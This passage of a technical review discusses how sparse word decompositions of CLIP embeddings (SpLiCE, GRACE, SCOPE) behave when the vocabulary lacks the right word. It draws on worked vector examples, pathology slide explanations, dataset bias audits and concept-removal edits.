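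SITH compared these approaches on directions from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, using between 5 and 50 words. Adding more of the nearest words hardly improved the reconstruction, while sums built by a greedy solver came much closer to the directions. A language model rated the nearest words as more coherent. But in the apple example, "red" and "scarlet" would probably be rated higher than "red" and "apple", although only the second pair names both concepts. The experiment used weights rather than photographs, but the argument applies to any vector that combines two concepts.

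A sum of words still doesn't record how the concepts fit together. "Red" plus "apple" describes a red apple and a green apple on a red cloth equally well. A two-word entry such as "red apple" would remove the ambiguity only if CLIP scores the two pictures differently against the phrase. Peirone and colleagues build GRACE on earlier findings that CLIP often treats text as a bag of words when matching it with images, so the match depends much more on which words are present than on how they relate. If so, both pictures might match "red apple" about equally well.

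Bhalla and colleagues joined two captions into one text and tried to rebuild its vector as a weighted sum of the separate captions' vectors. The best weights averaged 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, and the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the real one was 0.88. When they placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image, the weights were 0.48 and 0.45 and the cosine was 0.76. They see these results as preliminary evidence that CLIP adds concepts together.

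The sums are approximate, since a cosine of 0.88 leaves 23% of the squared length unexplained and a cosine of 0.76 leaves 42%. The first caption also counted for more on average, so CLIP's text encoder is somewhat sensitive to order. The check didn't test whether CLIP matches each adjective to the right noun, because it kept each caption and each picture whole.

A method can score well on a test of arrangement even if it cannot represent arrangement. GRACE produces one set of weights for a whole clip, with no information about the order of events, yet its weights had a correlation of 51.6 with human ratings of how similar the order of actions was. Videos with the same sequence of actions usually contain the same actions, so a method that ignores order can still predict these ratings fairly well.

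Phrases are most useful when their meaning differs from that of their parts. "Macro shot", which SpLiCE returned for one close-up photograph, does not mean "macro" plus "shot", and "lcd display" helped distinguish digital clocks from clocks with hands. The rule that removes redundant bigrams is meant to keep such phrases and drop plain combinations. Phrases may matter less for accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern of results when they repeated their main experiments with 10,000 single words and no bigrams, but they also switched to one of OpenAI's CLIP models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the phrases.

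A phrase can also lead readers to infer too much. Someone who sees "black dog" in an explanation will assume the dog is black, but if CLIP matched the phrase as a bag of words, a brown dog beside a black cat could produce the same entry. Comparing photographs in which the two animals' colours are swapped would show whether the weight of "black dog" follows the dog's colour. Without such a test, it is safer to conclude only that CLIP detected a dog and something black.

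## What an explanation says when the right word is missing

Every word list has gaps. If a concept in the image has no entry, the solver either gives weight to words with similar vectors or leaves that part of the image vector out of the sum. Either way, the reader gets a short list of weighted words, with no sign that one is missing.

### Taking "beach" off the list

In the earlier example, the picture of a dog on a beach had the vector z = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the atoms for "dog" and "beach" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Suppose the list has no "beach" but does have "sand", with the atom (0, 0.8, 0.6). "Sand" has a cosine of 0.8 with "beach", but it also has a component along the third axis, where the picture has nothing. The table compares three lists, keeping the atoms fixed and leaving out the image mean:

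| Word list | Weights without a penalty | Reconstruction cosine without a penalty | Weights at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "beach" | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| "dog", "sand" | 0.80, 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.60, 0.28 |
| "dog" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the sum is (0.8, 0.384, 0.288). It recovers about two thirds of the beach component and adds a component along the third axis that isn't in the picture. A cosine of 0.93 is high for SpLiCE, and "dog" and "sand" would sensibly describe a dog in a sandpit, so nothing suggests that a word is missing. In the third row, the explanation omits the background. "Dog" has the same weight in every row, so its weight doesn't show that a word is missing either.

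The penalty can also keep a substitute word out of the explanation. At λ = 0.5, "beach" would keep a weight of 0.1, but "sand" would get zero weight because its similarity to the image is only 0.48.

GRACE, the trained method of Peirone and colleagues, behaves differently because its weights always add up to one. Suppose it gives "dog" 0.5, "beach" 0.3 and "sand" 0.2. Deleting "beach" without retraining would raise "dog" to 0.71 and "sand" to 0.29, making both look more important than before.

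### Paraphrases and stand-ins

Substitute words can be harmless, as when SpLiCE described curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". But the description works only if the reader takes the three terms together, since someone who read "poodle" as a separate object in the picture would be misled.

"Doll", which SpLiCE returned for people in kimonos, is harder to interpret, because the explanation would contain the same word whether it came from the bias that Bhalla and colleagues suspect or from a gap in the list. If there is a gap, the image vectors might encode something like a formal pose or white make-up, and "doll" might be the nearest available word.

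The other words in an explanation sometimes help to show whether a concept is standing in for a missing name. Peirone and colleagues found that GRACE's strongest concept for volcanoes was "volcano", so "chile" and "indonesia" were not filling in for a missing name. They probably reflect an association between volcanoes and places. For rickshaws, where "tokyo" came first, the four concepts they print don't include "rickshaw", and "bike" and "fast delivery" could be the list's closest words for the vehicle. Oscilloscopes activated "ultrasound" and "heartbeat", perhaps because their screens show a moving trace, as heart monitors do. Peirone and colleagues don't report whether the vocabulary contains "rickshaw" or "oscilloscope", though this would be quick to check.

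Another clue is that the same term appears for otherwise different objects, as "casio g" does for devices with digital displays. Even then, CLIP may associate displays with the brand, and the brand may also get extra weight because the list has no better term.

### Missing features on microscope slides

A missing concept is harder to notice than a strange word, because researchers need to know what the explanation should have contained. Pathology has such cases, since textbooks describe how many cancers look under the microscope.

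*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses SpLiCE to explain classifiers that distinguish, for example, types of kidney cancer. Each classifier cuts a digitised slide into thousands of tiles and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to the tiles it has learned to treat as relevant. The paper's method, SCOPE, uses a version of CLIP trained on pathology images to decompose this average over 989 terms mined from the captions of teaching videos. It calculates each term's contribution to the prediction by multiplying the term's weight by the classifier's response to that term's atom. A language model then summarises the contributions for a whole class in one to three sentences.

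For 11 classes, the researchers had a pathologist-reviewed description of the typical tissue. GPT-5.2 compared each summary with this reference and measured the share of the summary's claims that were correct (precision) and the share of the reference features that the summary included (recall). F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.50 for SCOPE and 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. A pathologist's scores for 47 explanations agreed closely with the automatic ones.

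The researchers then added the missing terms from each class's reference description to the list and ran SCOPE again. Recall rose by 8 percentage points on average and F1 by 5 points. Classes with more missing terms generally gained more (correlation 0.65). The largest gain was for hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, where recall rose by 33 points. About a third of this cancer's reference features had therefore been absent from the explanation and appeared once the list had words for them.

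A longer list from the same source did not have this effect. Scores with 3,346 terms were statistically indistinguishable from scores with 989, although a list of 97 terms did clearly worse. The missing terms evidently described features that the captions rarely or never mentioned, so taking more words from those captions didn't add them.

The gains probably overstate what someone could achieve in practice, because the added terms came from the correct answer, which a researcher looking for unknown signs of a disease doesn't have. Even with the gaps filled, the average F1 was only about 0.55, so most errors had other causes. The choice of CLIP model mattered far more. With the same list, average F1 was 0.50 with SCOPE's usual model, but 0.27 and 0.22 with two other pathology models, although all three supported accurate classifiers.

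A pathologist's review of the errors supports this. The most common error was a term that did not apply to the organ shown. Some of these errors came from the text encoder, which gave nearly identical vectors to "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", a kind of abnormal skin cell. The method can therefore choose a wrong word even when the right one is on the list, so a strange word does not prove that the list has a gap. An absent word does not prove it either, because, as Lazard and colleagues point out, the slides in a particular dataset may not show every feature described in the literature.

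### What a low reconstruction cosine can mean

A low reconstruction cosine may have causes other than missing words. SpLiCE's cosines are low, often no better than with random vectors in place of words. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic content such as lighting, and Peirone and colleagues attribute it to the differing geometries of image and text vectors.

Missing words would lower the cosine in the same way, as a second picture shows. This one really is of a dog in a sandpit. Its vector has length one and consists of "dog" with a weight of 0.8, "sand" with a weight of 0.48, and a component of length 0.36 for the lighting, at right angles to every word. The unpenalised solution is "dog" at 0.8 and "sand" at 0.48, with a cosine of 0.93, which is the same result as for the dog on the beach when "beach" was missing. Only the direction of the remainder differs, and SpLiCE's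 explanations don't normally include that.

Bhalla and colleagues support their view by noting that zero-shot accuracy stays high while the cosine is low. This makes it unlikely that the list lacks many of the words needed to separate the classes, but it is weak evidence about other words. Removing "beach" from the list would lower the cosine without making dogs harder to tell from cats. For ImageNet's animal species, the list clearly did lack words needed to separate the classes, since adding the class names raised accuracy.

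An experiment by Peirone and colleagues gives some support to the geometric explanation. When they removed GRACE's learned rotation of the word vectors, faithfulness on a video retrieval test fell from 77.86% to 67.08%. The list of 700 terms stayed the same, so missing words can't explain the drop. However, GRACE's published description doesn't mention subtracting the image and text means, so the rotation may mostly correct a mismatch that SpLiCE already reduces by centring.

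The same experiment gives a reason not to judge a list by fit alone. When Peirone and colleagues replaced the rotation with an unrestricted linear map, faithfulness rose to 79.94%, but the concept weights agreed less well with human judgements of which videos were similar. The correlation (multiplied by 100) was 53.9 with no transformation, 51.0 with the rotation and 48.3 with the unrestricted map. Peirone and colleagues also accept that some concepts may be missing from the vocabulary or hard to put into words, and leave the unexplained remainder to future work.

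The cosine of a single image is a poor way to detect a missing word, even if only one of these causes varies. Suppose words can't express half of an image vector's squared length. A complete list would then give a cosine of 0.71. Replacing "beach" with "sand" would lower it to 0.66, and having neither word would lower it to 0.57. When *What's in an Earth Embedding?* applied SpLiCE to geographical locations, the cosine varied between locations with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model and the set of locations. A drop of 0.05 from one missing word would be indistinguishable from variation of that size.

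### Audits that depend on one word

Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to look for stereotypes in CIFAR100. Among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" were "swimwear" and "bra". For "man", the only clothing terms in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

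The finding depended on the words "swimwear" and "bra" passing the filter for unsafe captions. If the filter had removed both, the solver might have used "beach" or "summer" instead, and an auditor could have concluded that the pictures of women were mostly taken on holiday. If the list had no good substitute, the audit might have found nothing unusual. Comparing the classes also requires words for what men wear. The list included "trunks", which Bhalla and colleagues counted as a swimwear term, although the word also refers to trees and luggage.

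When an audit finds a problem, it is easy to confirm by looking at the pictures. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the list may have had no word for the problem. The same limitation applies when the auditor chooses the word in advance. Bhalla and colleagues compared the weight of "desert" in CIFAR100's pictures of camels and kangaroos and found that deserts were more common with camels. That comparison requires "desert" to be on the list, and someone who didn't suspect the background would not have thought to check it.

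The problem also affects methods that look for unsafe content inside a model. *From Weights to Concepts* suppresses such content by weakening directions in CLIP's weights, and it describes each direction with terms from its concept pool. If someone had removed the offensive terms from the pool, the directions that most needed weakening would probably have had harmless-looking descriptions.

### Edits that leave a concept behind

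Some users want to remove a concept from a decomposition as well as find it, usually by setting its weight to zero. In the example, someone who wanted to remove the background would find no weight for "beach", and "sand" would keep its weight of 0.28 and carry much of the same information. If the list had neither word, there would be no background weight to set to zero, but the original embedding would still contain the background.

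Bhalla and colleagues tried such an edit on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds are on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. They trained a classifier on SpLiCE's weights, then removed its access to "bamboo", "forest" and the few other land words mentioned earlier. Accuracy for waterbirds on land, the group with the worst accuracy, rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97.

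The list suited this task. "Bamboo" was the most heavily weighted concept for landbirds in the training images (an average weight of 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds). Even so, the classifier misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land after the edit. Other land words, such as "woods" or "path", may have kept their weights, and land features with no word in the list may still have been represented by the weights of related words. Waterbirds may also be harder to recognise on any background. Accuracy for waterbirds on water would help separate these explanations, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report it.

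Their edit of CelebA portraits leaves a similar doubt. With a classifier trained on the weights, removing "eyewear" and "glasses" lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.59 and accuracy at classifying gender from 0.89 to 0.85. If half the test portraits had glasses, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the weights of other words may still have held some information about glasses.

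Peirone and colleagues also deleted concepts, but to test how much a method relies on a single word. They took pairs of similar videos from ConVisBench, set the strongest concept's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights and compared the videos again. In the pairs they show, the similarity score fell sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE, which spreads its weight over more concepts.

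They deleted the concept after the solver had finished, so this doesn't quite test a missing word. Setting "beach" to zero after solving leaves only "dog" and a cosine of 0.8, whereas removing "beach" from the list beforehand lets the solver use "sand" and gives 0.93. Deleting a finished weight therefore shows an explanation that omits the concept, but it can miss the more misleading case in which another word replaces it.

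### Locations and trained prompts

Gaps are more likely when researchers apply decompositions to unusual material. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* decomposes embeddings that represent a latitude and longitude. Its vocabulary is the 2,000 most frequent nouns in captions that GPT-4o wrote for satellite images. Decompositions with about 8 to 15 words had average cosines between 0.30 and 0.46. For Siberia, the GeoCLIP model gave "tundra" but also several general words unrelated to geography. The researchers note that people photograph Siberia less than places like Paris, for which GeoCLIP's terms were much more specific.

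The word list may have contributed. GeoCLIP learned from ground-level Flickr photographs, while the list describes views from above. The researchers also had a list of 10,000 terms from geotagged photographs, such as "andes" and "rocky mountains", but they used it only to map GeoCLIP's embedding space. Decomposing the same locations with both lists would show whether the general words for Siberia were substitutes for missing ones.

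The paper suggests that SpLiCE can reveal "concept gaps" in location embeddings, but it can do so only if the vocabulary has a word for the concept. If "permafrost" never appears for Siberia, the embedding may not encode it, or the list may not contain it. Comparing models is safer, and the paper compares four of them using one vocabulary. If a sensible term appears for a region with one model but not with another, the term is on the list, so the cause must be the second model's embedding or the text encoder that the researchers matched to it.

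There may be no word for what a trained prompt encodes. Kamiya and colleagues compared the ten strongest words for a prompt before and after training, and on average 1.6 of the original ten remained. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the average was only 0.3. The researchers say this may be partly because the word list has few satellite terms.

Other evidence makes it less convincing that the list simply lacked the right words. Before training, the same list supplied "farmland" and "crops" for annual crop land, so it did have suitable words. Training also improved accuracy on EuroSAT by 60.3 percentage points, more than on any of the other ten datasets, so its prompts may have changed the most. After training, "baseman" became prominent for crop land and also rose for a class of lined textures. Training probably moved both prompts in a direction that ordinary text seldom takes, and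 "baseman" happened to lie near it, since it is unlikely that both prompts acquired a connection with baseball. The gap between image and text vectors can't be responsible, because the prompts are text vectors.

### Looking for gaps

The most direct check for a missing word is to examine the remainder that the sum leaves unexplained. With the list "dog" and "sand" and λ = 0.2, the remainder is (0.2, 0.376, −0.168). A word outside the list would enter the solution if its similarity to this remainder exceeded λ, provided its atom was centred on the same mean. "Beach" has a similarity of 0.376, so it passes. Rerunning the solver with "beach" included gives it a weight of 0.4 and removes "sand". A program can screen millions of phrases this way and rerun the solver only for the few that pass.

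One image's remainder may be mostly lighting or other noise. Averaging the remainders of many similar images largely cancels noise that varies from image to image but keeps the effect of a missing word. The penalty also leaves part of every chosen word in the remainder, and refitting those words without a penalty removes it. After that, subtracting the average remainder of all images is useful because a mismatch between image and text vectors could leave the same trace in every remainder.

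SCOPE keeps track of the remainder in terms of the prediction:

class score = (sum of the terms' contributions) + (the classifier's response to the remainder) + a constant

A large response to the remainder would mean that the prediction depended on something the words had not captured. When Lazard and colleagues dropped the remainder, the classifiers' AUROC (the chance that a classifier scores a slide from the class above one from outside it) fell by only 2 points on average. Yet the average F1 of the explanations was only 0.50. The terms preserved most of what the classifiers needed even when many of them were wrong, so a small response to the remainder does not prove that the words are right.

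*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) automates the search for words missing from a classifier's concept list. The method starts with general concepts and terms related to the classes, then fills gaps from a larger candidate list of objects, attributes and relationships. If the candidate list also lacks a concept, that concept remains unnamed.

Adding candidates by hand can also help explain a suspicious word. If "doll" disappears after someone adds "formal pose" and "white make-up", it was probably a substitute for those missing words. Adding "kimono doll" is a poor test because the new entry includes the doll concept and can replace "doll" even if the association is wrong. Comparing CLIP's similarity to "doll" for images of people in kimonos and people in other formal dress would test the association without relying on the solver.

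Another check is to take photographs that people have labelled as beaches, remove "beach" and its close synonyms from the list, and record which words, if any, replace them in the explanation. Repeating this for a few hundred common words would show how often the result is a fair paraphrase, a misleading word or no replacement at all. The atoms should stay centred on the original mean, so that the deletion is the only change.

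Comparing two vocabularies can reveal words that one has and the other lacks, as the difference between GRACE's two lists on flowers may have done. This works best if the lists come from different kinds of source. Two lists drawn from web captions will probably share many gaps, and comparing them won't reveal a word that both lack.

Lazard and colleagues measured how much explanations improved when they filled known gaps, but only for pathology. No study appears to have measured how reliably people can find gaps in decompositions of everyday photographs by inspecting remainders, deleting known words or comparing word lists.
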